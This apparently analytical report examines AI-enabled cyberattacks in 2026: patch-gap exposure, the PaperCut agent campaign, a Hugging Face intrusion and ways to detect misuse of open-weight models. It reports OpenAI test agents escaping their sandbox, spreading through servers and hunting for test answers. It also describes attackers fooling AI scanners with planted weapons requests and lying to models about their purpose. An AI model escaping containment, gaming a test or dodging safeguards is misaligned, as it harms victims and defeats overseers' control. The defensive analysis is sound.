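| Situation | Exploit ready after | Repair reaches users after | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
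| Firefox, an expert who needs a month | 30 days | 19 days | None |
| Firefox, Mythos Preview's first exploit | 1 hour | 19 days | About 19 days |
| Firefox with weekly releases, GLM-5.3 | Half a day to 2 days | 7 days | 5 to 6.5 days |
| Well-managed Windows devices, Mythos Preview | Less than a day | 11 days | Over 10 days |
| Flaws that attackers already use, typical organisation | Less than a day | 43 days | Over 42 days |

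The times in the Firefox rows end at the release, so people who don't restart their browser are exposed for longer. The third row assumes that an attacker begins as soon as the repair is public and that the next weekly release contains it. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues used Microsoft's Autopatch service, which typically offers an update to 90% of a company's devices by day seven and forces a restart on day 11. The last row combines two figures from Aspen Digital: an average of less than a day between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack, and a median of 43 days to completely fix known exploited flaws, up from 32.

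In the first row, slow exploit-writing protects users completely. In the other rows it hardly helps, and almost all of the exposure is the time it takes to release and install the repair. A faster model would therefore add little exposure in these cases, although it could let attackers exploit flaws that current models can't. Defenders would change exposure far more by cutting the 43 days to seven. Many users are never attacked while they are exposed.

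### "Black October"

In October 2026, several serious flaws and attacks became public within days of each other. Sundararajan says cybersecurity practitioners named the month "Black October", and Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* found the name in use on online forums. The name covers new flaws, attacks in progress and at least one older break-in. The evidence that AI was involved is much stronger for some of these than for others.

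| Event | AI's part in it |
|---|---|
| Two critical flaws in PHP | Established: researchers found them with AI models |
| Weak security keys issued by the Indian company eMudhra | "Possibly" found with AI, according to eMudhra |
| A GitLab flaw with the highest possible severity rating | Probable |
| A Java flaw rated 9.1 out of 10 | Probable |
| A Microsoft update repairing over 1,400 flaws | Claude apparently helped find many of them |
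| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | A criminal used AI agents, according to Reuters |
| Malicious code sent through the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program | None reported |

The PHP case is the clearest. Two groups found the flaws, the security firm Calif using OpenAI's models and Google's security company Wiz using its own. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work. The weakness had been there for two decades before AI revealed it, and the GitLab flaw had been present in 12 years of releases.

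The PHP flaws also show how difficult it is to time an announcement. According to Hindustan Times, the maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of the repair so that website owners could be ready to install it. Besides the accidental video, a security company published its own version of the fix six hours early, which gave attackers another source of information. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that the US National Security Agency told website owners to install the repair immediately or go offline until they could. The internet company Cloudflare then detected millions of attempts to use the flaws, though it is unclear from that count how many succeeded.

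The AOMEI case is part of "Black October" only because of when it became public. Attackers had tampered with the company's update servers between April and July. Daily Dot also points out that the disclosure of a flaw doesn't mean anyone has used it in an attack, a distinction that some alarmed commenters online missed.

AI's influence is easier to see in the total number of reported flaws. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) cites a Yahoo Finance calculation that the US government's vulnerability database gained nearly 17,500 entries in October, about four times as many as a year earlier. Google's threat researchers, cited by the Center for AI Safety, say the monthly rate of disclosures has doubled this year because of AI.

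Some of the increase may come from changes in record-keeping. Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own staff into one entry and now publishes one for each, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that the number of entries is not a reliable measure of security, partly because companies don't have to register flaws they find themselves. Firefox 159 has 167 entries, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. That is about 1% of October's total, so Mozilla's change can't explain much of the rise, though similar changes at many companies could. Most of the increase is probably real and due to AI. But it is an increase in flaws found, and Mozilla reported no attacks using any of the 167.

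### Shortening the exposure

Automatic updates save the time users would spend deciding whether to install a repair. Firefox downloads its updates in the background and needs only a restart. But a faulty update can stop a system from working, so many organisations test updates first. The head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by International Business Times, partly blames recent outages at large companies on the side effects of patching and configuration changes. As the AOMEI attack shows, people who trust an update channel will also install whatever an attacker puts into it.

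Software makers can also release repairs more often. Mozilla now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Chrome also has weekly updates. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. Users would need to install a repair within 12 hours of its becoming public to be safe from an attack as fast as GLM-5.3's fastest, and few organisations could test and install every update that quickly.

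For open-source software, it may be easier to keep the repair hidden until it is ready to install. Mozilla already describes security repairs in its public code as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 recognised them anyway. Mozilla also withholds some of the tests written for a repair, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw. On 29 October, it announced that it also plans to schedule some repairs so that fixes to different layers of the browser's defences are not visible at the same time (Thomas, *Firefox*). An attacker who learns of a flaw in one layer would then have fewer clues to a flaw in the next.

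Keeping repairs secret until the update is released could have made Epoch AI's attacks more difficult. Once the update is out, attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the new program with the old one, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Secrecy therefore removes at most the time attackers have between a repair becoming public and the update's release, but this was a median of 19 days for the Firefox repairs that Xiao and colleagues studied. Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can check the repair.

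### Having fewer flaws to repair

Mozilla hopes the supply of zero-days will eventually run out. It argues in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* that attackers benefit when machines could find a flaw but people can't, because an attacker can spend months looking for just one. If finding flaws becomes easy for everyone, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla's hope corresponds to the favourable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where defenders have found nearly every flaw.

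By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox, even though Mozilla had already searched the code with several generations of leading models, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. It also showed that 30 known problems were worse than Mozilla had thought. In Linux, the system that runs many of the world's servers, it wrote working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. An earlier OpenAI model using the same search tool had managed 166. Each new model may be finding flaws that the last one couldn't, so a quiet period after a search is weak evidence that the code is free of flaws.

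Programmers can also prevent whole groups of flaws. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out most of these errors. Tamindir reports that 97 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, including 77 of the 108 rated high, came from one kind of memory error, using memory that the program had already given up. Switching to a memory-safe language could therefore remove a large share of Firefox's flaws, but rewriting millions of lines of code takes years and can introduce new mistakes. Switching languages would not have fixed eMudhra's keys, which were weak because the numbers in them were far too short.

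Another method is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. Sundararajan reports that Anthropic applied it to more than 100 open-source libraries and found errors that trillions of test runs had missed. A proof covers only the written requirements, so it can miss a mistake in the specification.

### Old systems and unpaid maintainers

Some devices will never get the repair. Firefox 159 doesn't run on Windows 8.1 or earlier, or on macOS 10.14 or earlier. Mozilla directs people with those systems to an older version, which it plans to update until March 2027. After that, a repair to the current Firefox could reveal a flaw that also exists in the old version, where nobody will fix it. The patch gap would then never close, and the owner would have to replace the machine or take it off the internet. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial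 controllers, medical devices and internet-connected appliances to become more exposed for similar reasons. Many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or by the manufacturer.

Volunteers maintain much of the software that others depend on. When the official PHP repair left out older versions, the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý helped provide updates for them. Companies have begun to support maintainers. Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that will help maintainers handle incoming reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative led the team that wrote the PHP repairs, and when OpenAI reported the 304 critical Linux flaws to the maintainers, it included proposed repairs.

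A proposed repair saves some work, but someone who knows the code still has to decide whether it is correct and whether it will break anything else. Paying maintainers gives them more time to do this. Companies fix their own code quickly, which suggests that payment would help, though a company also has control over releases that paying a volunteer doesn't provide. If only one person understands a program, training a second expert will take time even with funding.

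### US government measures

The US government has tried to speed up several of these steps through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Aspen Digital, the order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers share their most capable models with the government for a risk review up to 30 days before release. It also directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to better protect civilian federal systems and to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools.

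CISA carried out part of the order through Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which ranks flaws for civilian federal agencies by urgency. The ranking depends on whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate its use, and how much control a successful attack would give them. Ranking is sensible when agencies have too many repairs to install at once. But the Windows results suggest that the rankings will need frequent revision, because a flaw that looks impractical to exploit one month may be easy to exploit with a model released the next. The directive doesn't bind private companies, hospitals or local water utilities.

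The order's other main measure is a clearinghouse, a central body for passing on reports of flaws and coordinating the response. The government announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and it reportedly builds on a platform that CISA already sponsors for disclosing flaws. Such a body could spare maintainers from answering several reports of the same flaw, which matters more if different teams using AI models keep finding the same flaws. It could also decide which of thousands of reports deserve attention first.

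There is little evidence of results. Aspen Digital welcomed Gold Eagle in August but found too little public information to judge how it would check repairs, set priorities or help organisations that can't make the repairs themselves. The clearinghouse also risked duplicating the work of existing private programmes for open-source software, most of which did not include the US government. Aspen Digital wants CISA to combine AI tools with training and help in checking the tools' output, because a small utility that receives a thousand unverified warnings may be no better able to protect itself.

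## Protecting critical infrastructure when attackers get in

Critical infrastructure means the systems that daily life depends on, such as hospitals, water supplies and power grids. Their operators can't repair every flaw in time, so some attackers will get in. An intruder often starts with control of a single machine. The harm depends on what that machine can reach, how soon someone notices the intrusion, and whether the operator can keep working without its computers.

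### The PaperCut campaign

Schools, libraries and offices use a program called PaperCut to manage and charge for printing. In late August 2026, its maker warned customers about two flaws that attackers were already using, and released emergency fixes. On 31 August, four days after the warning, another attacker began building exploits for the same flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that observes attackers through a worldwide network of decoy machines, reconstructed what happened next.

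The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI agents that ran on a DeepSeek model and on Codex, OpenAI's software for operating coding agents. They compared the program before and after the repair to find the flaws, then practised on a small purpose-built network. Meanwhile, they compiled a list of exposed PaperCut servers, partly from a commercial service that scans the internet.

| Time since the work began | What happened |
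|---|---|
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Full administrator control of that organisation's network |
| About 18 hours | Mass attack begins: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour |
| About 2 days | Last recorded break-in |

The agents broke into at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, but they broke into organisations in several of those, including China and Pakistan.

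Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes an AI-run campaign against PaperCut software, whose tools could handle 200 targets at once and retry failed ones up to 100 times. Blackpoint's researchers saw no new hacking technique in it. They think AI mattered mainly because it saved people the work of debugging, tracking and retrying attacks on hundreds of systems.

Breaking into a print server does not give an attacker control of the whole organisation. In a typical Windows network, a server called the domain controller checks everyone's logins, and a domain administrator can control almost every account and machine. GreyNoise saw the agents collect login details in 280 of the 440 cases, but they became domain administrators at only 12 organisations. They did so by three routes.

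| How the agents gained full control | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|
| They copied an administrator's login secrets from the print server | Keeping powerful accounts off ordinary servers |
| They used two Windows flaws from 2021 | Installing a repair that was years old |
| PaperCut was running on the domain controller or under an administrator's account | Giving the print program its own machine and a limited account |

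Ordinary defences probably protected some of the other 383 organisations, which made up 97% of the victims, but not necessarily all of them. GreyNoise notes that the attacker didn't follow up on every break-in straight away, and had not gained full control of these organisations when the company last looked. Its timeline seems to place eight of the 12 takeovers among the 78 organisations that the agents entered in the first hour. If so, the attacker took over about 10% of the early victims and 1% of the rest. The later victims are unlikely to have been so much better defended, so the attacker's failure to follow up probably explains much of the difference.

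Where the agents gained full control, it took them between five and 144 minutes. They needed seven minutes at one US high school. They then copied the organisation's entire store of login secrets, so the victim can't get rid of the agents just by repairing the print server. The attacker's purpose is still unclear, but GreyNoise says earlier PaperCut break-ins have led to extortion. GreyNoise worked with other companies to warn the victims.

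### Making the first machine less useful

Taking a system off the public internet is often the cheapest protection. PaperCut's maker gave this advice along with its fix, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026). A server that outsiders can't reach won't appear in an internet scan, and attackers can't exploit it until they find another way into the network. But people often need remote access, such as an engineer who looks after pumps at 20 sites or a manufacturer that supports a hospital's scanner. Those connections can go through a protected network that admits only named people, though an attacker who breaks into the engineer's company may still be able to use them.

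A filter in front of an exposed server can also help. In at least one case, Cloudflare's web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a program, stopped the PaperCut agents. The filter checks the content of a request, so it can work whether a person or an AI wrote it. But an agent can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, so a filter works better as temporary protection before a repair than as a substitute for one.

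Strong authentication requires more than a password, such as a physical key that the user plugs in. It makes stolen passwords much less useful, however convincing the phishing email that obtained them. It doesn't help when a software flaw lets the attacker skip the login page, as the PaperCut flaws did. It is also harder to apply to the accounts that programs use to log in to each other, because nobody is there to plug in a key.

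Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access needed for its job. A print server needs to know who is printing, but it doesn't need to create administrator accounts. Operators often fail to apply this principle because default settings grant broad access and changing them might break something. PaperCut, a print management program, runs by default with the highest privileges on a Windows machine. If its maker could lower that default, the change would protect even customers who have no security staff to follow a guide to safer settings.

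Separating networks limits how far an intruder can travel. A water company can keep the computers that control its pumps apart from the ones that handle email and bills, so that a clerk's mistake doesn't affect the water supply. Over time, though, people add connections between the two networks for convenience, and a shared login server can undo the separation entirely, because whoever controls it can log in on both sides. Separation is harder for hospitals, because their scanners and laboratory machines need to send results to patients' records.

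### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of a working security team defending against AI agents is from July 2026, when agents powered by OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) had reduced the models' refusals for the test and placed them in a closed environment. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetches software packages, then searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test. This was a loss of control, not misuse, but it shows how fast agents attack and what responding to them involves.

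The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in with a malicious dataset that made the company's processing software run their code. They then took over the machine, collected login credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that most of the attack after the first break-in relied on exposed credentials for automated accounts. It recommends three familiar remedies: giving those accounts little access, making their credentials expire quickly, and watching for strange behaviour.

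Hugging Face, which uses language models to sort through its security alerts, detected the agents from a combination of signals in their behaviour. Rob Lee, who helped write a review of the incident, explains in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that each early probe had looked too minor on its own to pass on to a person. An alarm that checks one event at a time can miss an attacker who makes thousands of small attempts. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had been a weak point.

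The investigators then had over 17,000 recorded events to explain. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that safeguards on two closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked their requests for help. The team ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually have taken days. Running the model itself also meant that no stolen credentials left the company.

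Hugging Face says the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises organisations to prepare before an emergency by choosing and testing a model that can run on their own machines. OpenAI later admitted the company to its vetted-access programme, though access would have helped more a week earlier. Few hospitals have the hardware or staff to run their own model, so most would probably need to arrange in advance for a security firm to do it.

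The damage was small. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But the defenders don't deserve all the credit. The agents were looking for test answers, and they were more careful than an extortion gang with the same access would have been. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

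Lee recommends trapping such agents with decoys, like a fake password left in a file or a server that does nothing. Staff have no reason to touch a decoy, so almost any use of it should raise an alarm, and agents seem to have trouble telling decoys from the real thing. But the success of decoys can make detection look easier than it is. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* reports that in September 2026 the company's sensors recognised an attack on an undisclosed flaw as malicious within seconds, but those sensors exist to attract attackers. On an ordinary network, staff do many legitimate things that look odd, and a tired technician may start ignoring the alarms they set off.

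### Cutting off the intruder and recovering

Detection limits the damage only if someone acts on it before the attacker gains full control:

*time to notice + time to isolate < time to full control*

The fastest PaperCut takeover took five minutes and the slowest took 144. If a school's alarm went off after two minutes and its only technician took an hour to disconnect the print server, the school would stop the slowest attack but be nearly an hour too late to stop the fastest. Security software that disconnects suspicious machines automatically could stop even the fastest.

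If a hospital or water plant isolates machines automatically, a false alarm could cut off one that someone needs, and an attacker might trigger the alarm on purpose. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* suggests that operators agree beforehand which restrictions are safe to impose at once, and leave riskier decisions to a responsible person. A water company could let software block remote logins immediately but allow only an engineer to stop a pump. Operators can also use the agreed restrictions when a software fix is available but they have to test it before installing it.

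Offline backups let an operator rebuild after a damaging attack, but restoring from them can fail. The operator may never have tried it, or the backup may have been made after the break-in and contain the attacker's tools. According to SANS, Hugging Face's team found test code that it couldn't distinguish from malicious programs, and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee thinks rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct every step of an attack in which the agents left misleading traces. Hugging Face could rebuild because it had clean copies and people who knew how to use them.

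Restarting a system doesn't prove that the attacker has gone. Stolen passwords still work until someone changes them. On industrial equipment, staff also need to check the settings and the physical process, since a controller that is running normally may be holding the wrong temperature.

Some operators can carry on by hand in the meantime. Hacking can't disable a hand-operated valve or the paper records that the Mississippi and Romanian hospitals switched to. But working by hand is slow and takes more people. Staff can also lose the skills, and a water plant that has run automatically for 20 years may no longer employ anyone who remembers how to run it manually. Regular drills would show whether the staff can still do it.

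### Tests without defenders

Most of these layers are missing from The Last Ones, AISI's undefended simulated network. A test there can show that an agent can complete a long attack, and it allows a fair comparison between two models because both face the same machines. It can't show how well either model would do against an organisation that responds to the attack.

A failed attempt in the simulation only wastes a little of the agent's time, but in a real network it might also alert someone. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, and each failure gave the company another chance to notice the attack. A model that finishes the simulated attack by trying everything could therefore do much worse against an active security team than a model that gets the same score with fewer failed attempts.

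The simulations can also make agents look weaker than they are, because the real internet gives them more to exploit. OpenAI's agents found credentials that strangers had left exposed, and used an unprotected program on another company's service as a base. OpenAI concludes from the incident that the abilities AISI measured carry over to real systems. The incident supports that conclusion for getting in, but defenders still make a difference, since Hugging Face's team detected and stopped the agents before OpenAI contacted it.

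A more useful test for operators would repeat the same attack on the same network, first with no defences and then with alarms, automatic isolation and limited accounts added one at a time. The testers would record how far the agents got before the defenders shut them out, and how much legitimate work the defences interrupted. A hospital that can afford only one improvement could then see which one to buy. Operators can't learn this from the PaperCut campaign, because the attacker chose which victims to pursue and nobody recorded what protection each of them had.

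### Operators who can't protect themselves

Of the 440 PaperCut installations that the agents broke into, 204 were in education, nine in government and eight in healthcare or social care. GreyNoise attributes education's share to who buys the program, not to the attacker's choice of targets. When an agent can attack everyone on a list, a small organisation can become a victim without being an attractive target.

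Old and specialised equipment adds to the problem. Eurasia Review reports that, according to researchers at Palo Alto Networks, attackers got into refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets in October 2026, and at over 100 more sites in at least ten other European countries in early November. They set some controllers to extreme temperatures and spoiled the food. There is no public evidence that AI agents took part, and it isn't clear how the attackers got in. France's national incident-response agency advised owners to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet, check the settings, and restore remote access only through protected networks. These steps don't depend on a fix from the manufacturer, so they are especially valuable for equipment that will never get one.

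Small operators also have weak financial reasons to protect themselves. Suppose a town's water company could pay €40,000 a year for a monitoring service that cuts its yearly chance of a serious shutdown from 5% to 2%. A shutdown would cost the company €300,000, and its customers €4 million in closed businesses and bottled water. (These numbers are invented.)

| Who benefits | Loss from a shutdown | Expected saving per year |
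|---|---|---|
| The water company | €300,000 | €9,000 |
| Its customers | €4 million | €120,000 |

The service is worth more than three times its price to the town as a whole, but the company would lose €31,000 a year by buying it. Residents can't easily push the company to spend more, because they have no other water supplier and can't inspect the company's security. Similar reasoning applies to a hospital whose patients bear much of the harm when it closes. A government can require the protection, pay for it, or do both. A requirement without money may achieve little if the operator has nobody to carry it out.

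The most prominent international appeal so far put the responsibility on operators. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on boards and executives to prepare for AI-assisted attacks within months, not years. A large bank can hire people to do this, but a rural water company may have no one to assign to the work, even if it fully agrees with the appeal.

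Aspen Digital argues that the US government has put more effort into restricting models than into helping such operators. In July the government announced ANCHOR-CI, an advisory framework for critical infrastructure, but its councils had no members when Aspen Digital reviewed it. Aspen Digital wants the first council to work on getting defensive AI to those who need it. It also wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful models and tools, like the list of free security tools the agency compiled before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

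AISI has published a case study in which it used leading models to confirm mistakes in the settings of its own cloud systems at fairly low cost. An operator has an advantage over an attacker because it can examine its network from the inside, while the attacker has to guess. But somebody still has to understand the results and change the settings. A school with an exposed print server would benefit more from an hour of a competent person's time than from a better model.

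Sharing that person among many organisations is probably the most realistic option. Several US groups already work this way, including university clinics whose students help local bodies, regional centres that monitor networks for several clients, and a volunteer organisation called the Cyber Resilience Corps. Aspen Digital supports a proposal from Ann Cleaveland of the University of California, Berkeley, to join them into one network called Project Kaleidoscope. Students and volunteers could take a server off the internet or test a backup, but they are less suited to monitoring a hospital's alarms overnight, which takes paid staff.

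It is hard to judge how much these efforts have achieved. Aspen Digital's review describes them without giving budgets or the number of utilities and hospitals they have reached, and the UK grants of up to £4 million for protecting societal systems are small given how many organisations need help. The usual measure of progress, the share of urgent repairs that an operator eventually installs, would also not have revealed the PaperCut problem. A school that repaired its server a week after the warning would have counted as a success, although the agents had finished their mass attack by then. Eurasia Review proposes measuring the time from a usable warning until someone confirms that the system has been repaired or disconnected. A programme that pays for local help could report that time before and after the help arrived.

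## Detecting misuse that no developer can see

The developer of a closed model can read its users' requests, so it may notice an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, nobody else sees the requests. Investigators then have to rely on traces the attacker leaves elsewhere, such as probes of other machines, leftover files and signs of rented or stolen computing power. These traces usually appear later than a request would, and few identify the model.

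### What attackers leave behind

| Source | Who holds the data | What it reveals | How it reaches people who can act | How an attacker escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack traffic and decoys | Security and internet companies, such as GreyNoise and Cloudflare | Which flaws attackers are using, and since when | Public warnings, lists of addresses to block | Attacking a few chosen targets from ordinary-looking addresses |
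| Attackers' exposed servers | Whoever finds them, often a security company | Tools, instructions, stolen data | Published reports, warnings to victims | Securing the server |
| Malware samples | Victims and antivirus companies | What the code does | Detection rules | Having a model write new code for each victim |
| Model-hosting sites | Hugging Face and similar companies | Which models people upload, and how often others download them | The site can remove a model | Downloading once, or getting a copy elsewhere |
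| Rented computing power | Cloud providers | Who pays, and for how many chips | Closed accounts, police requests | Owning the machine, or using a stolen account |
| Payments | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Where the money goes | Reports to police, frozen accounts | Using intermediaries, or attacking for other reasons than money |
| Victims' reports | Victims, insurers and investigators | What the attack did and what it cost | National cybersecurity agencies | Staying unnoticed, or choosing victims who keep quiet |

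Decoys miss attackers who don't search widely, and attackers can also avoid suspicion by sending traffic from a legitimate organisation's addresses. In spring 2026, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents there to steal thousands of other people's login credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the organisation's own addresses.

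Defenders can detect attackers who use the same software, whichever model the attackers use. ARTEX, for example, is an open-source security testing program that directs several AI agents through a break-in. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against targets including financial, healthcare and energy organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google has deployed rules that detect ARTEX by its behaviour. The rules will be less useful against attackers who build their own software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects such attacks to become stealthier.

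Malware samples may also become less useful. Antivirus companies can protect many customers by recognising code they have seen once, but some attack programs now call a model to write code for a single use. Other attackers try to confuse AI-based scanners. SiliconANGLE describes malicious files that contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that a model inspecting the file would refuse to continue and miss the harmful code.

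Companies that host models know even less about what happens after a download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. The company can count the downloads of a model that someone has altered to stop it refusing requests, but it can't tell which downloads are by criminals and which are by researchers studying safeguards.

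Some attackers may choose open-weight models partly to avoid monitoring. Google suspects that UNC6508, an alleged China-linked espionage group, ran such models inside cloud systems it had broken into. If so, no developer would have received the group's requests, and the victims would have paid for the computing. Only the victims and their cloud providers could have noticed the extra activity.

### The "exploit_agent" server

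*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 16 November 2026) describes a more automated system. Google's researchers found a staging server, a machine where attackers prepare their tools, that the operator had left exposed to the internet. It held a framework called exploit_agent, which could use both outside companies' models and models running locally.

When the makers of popular web applications announce a patch, the framework compares the code before and after it, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it, without a person approving each step. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic and Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI had already shown in tests that models could turn patches into exploits. Google then found that someone had built a system to do this against real targets.

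| Question | What Google found | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system attack without approval? | A framework set up to write and run exploits by itself | How often its exploits worked, and whether people took part in other stages |
| Did the operator break into anything? | Victims' data on the same server | Whether one of the system's own exploits obtained that data |
| Whom did the operator attack? | Signs of interest in French media, entertainment and education websites | The number of victims and their names |
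| Who was the operator? | Comments in Russian, including in a settings file | The person or group, and any link to a state |

NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out most of these gaps. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, goes further and describes an attack with no human involvement at any stage. Google's own forecast fits a narrower reading. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks only in the next three to six months. The settings file also called the system a "pilot". The server is strong evidence that someone had automated the steps from a published fix to an attempted break-in, but weak evidence that the whole intrusion ran by itself. The Russian comments are also weak evidence, since anyone can copy or fake them.

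Google could study exploit_agent because its operator was careless. If the operator had secured the server, defenders might have seen only a burst of attacks soon after each repair. Google also found another framework, "Recon", on an exposed server. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that this server revealed the agents' instructions and was soon managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Investigators therefore learn most about careless attackers, who may not be typical.

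### What a closed developer can catch

A closed developer can learn much more, sometimes early enough to intervene. In 2025, an Iranian group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST posed as university students and asked Google's Gemini model to help with a program for running commands remotely. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* (2025) reports that the group's code contained its control servers' addresses and its encryption keys, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign. If the group had run a model on its own computer instead, no developer would have seen the code.

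Anthropic's best-known case dates from September 2025, when the company noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Over about ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

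Anthropic could follow the operation from the requests, including how the work was divided between the model and its operators, and could cut off the attackers' access to the model. Google found exploit_agent's tools and some of the results, so it was harder for Google to establish what the agents had done by themselves. It could try to get exploit_agent's keys for outside models revoked, but the operator would still have the local models.

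Even so, developers of closed models miss some misuse. Attackers lie about their purpose, as a China-linked user did by telling Gemini that each request was for a hacking competition. An attacker can also split the work between several companies' models, so that no developer sees all of it. Comparing two versions of a program, as exploit_agent did, looks much like ordinary security work. Both companies' accounts also rest largely on private records that outsiders can't check.

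### Customer checks for computing power

Large models need expensive chips, which many attackers would have to rent. Google calls the cost of good models and powerful computing one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. A cloud provider that knows its customers might catch an attacker that no model developer can see, or at least help the police trace them later.

The US Department of Commerce proposed such checks in 2024. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. It would also have set requirements for foreign resellers. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

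A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does require some checks, but its purpose is to stop companies in restricted countries, including China, from getting round US export controls by using American chips remotely. Under the rule, issued by BIS (2026), the US bureau that administers those controls, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will give such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

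To show that they didn't know of a forbidden use, suppliers have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that a data centre's refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The rule also covers access through intermediaries.

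The rule could still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Its legal basis may also be open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations and had supported a bill to expand its authority.

Whatever happens to the rule, its threshold is far too high to catch a typical criminal. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H200 chips has over 1,100 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker could run the model on one server, using about 1% of the computing power the rule allows. A threshold low enough to catch that attacker would also cover many ordinary businesses.

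Customer checks will become even weaker as smaller models improve. Toner notes that tasks soon move from large clusters to gaming chips, and an attacker who owns such a chip has no reason to rent computing power. Attackers can also steal access. In several cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2026, they broke into cloud accounts to use the owners' computing power and AI services. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help in these cases, because the customer is the victim. A spending limit or an alarm for unusual use would help more.

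### Testing models before attackers use them

Government testers can measure what a new open-weight model can do and warn software makers and infrastructure operators without watching the model's users. Özcan and colleagues warn that without such testing, people may discover that a model is dangerous only after someone has misused it.

Testing would be most useful before the developer publishes the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after the weights became public. That was too late to influence the release, though the assessment could still help defenders set priorities. With earlier access, government testers could have used Z.ai's two-week delay to warn defenders.

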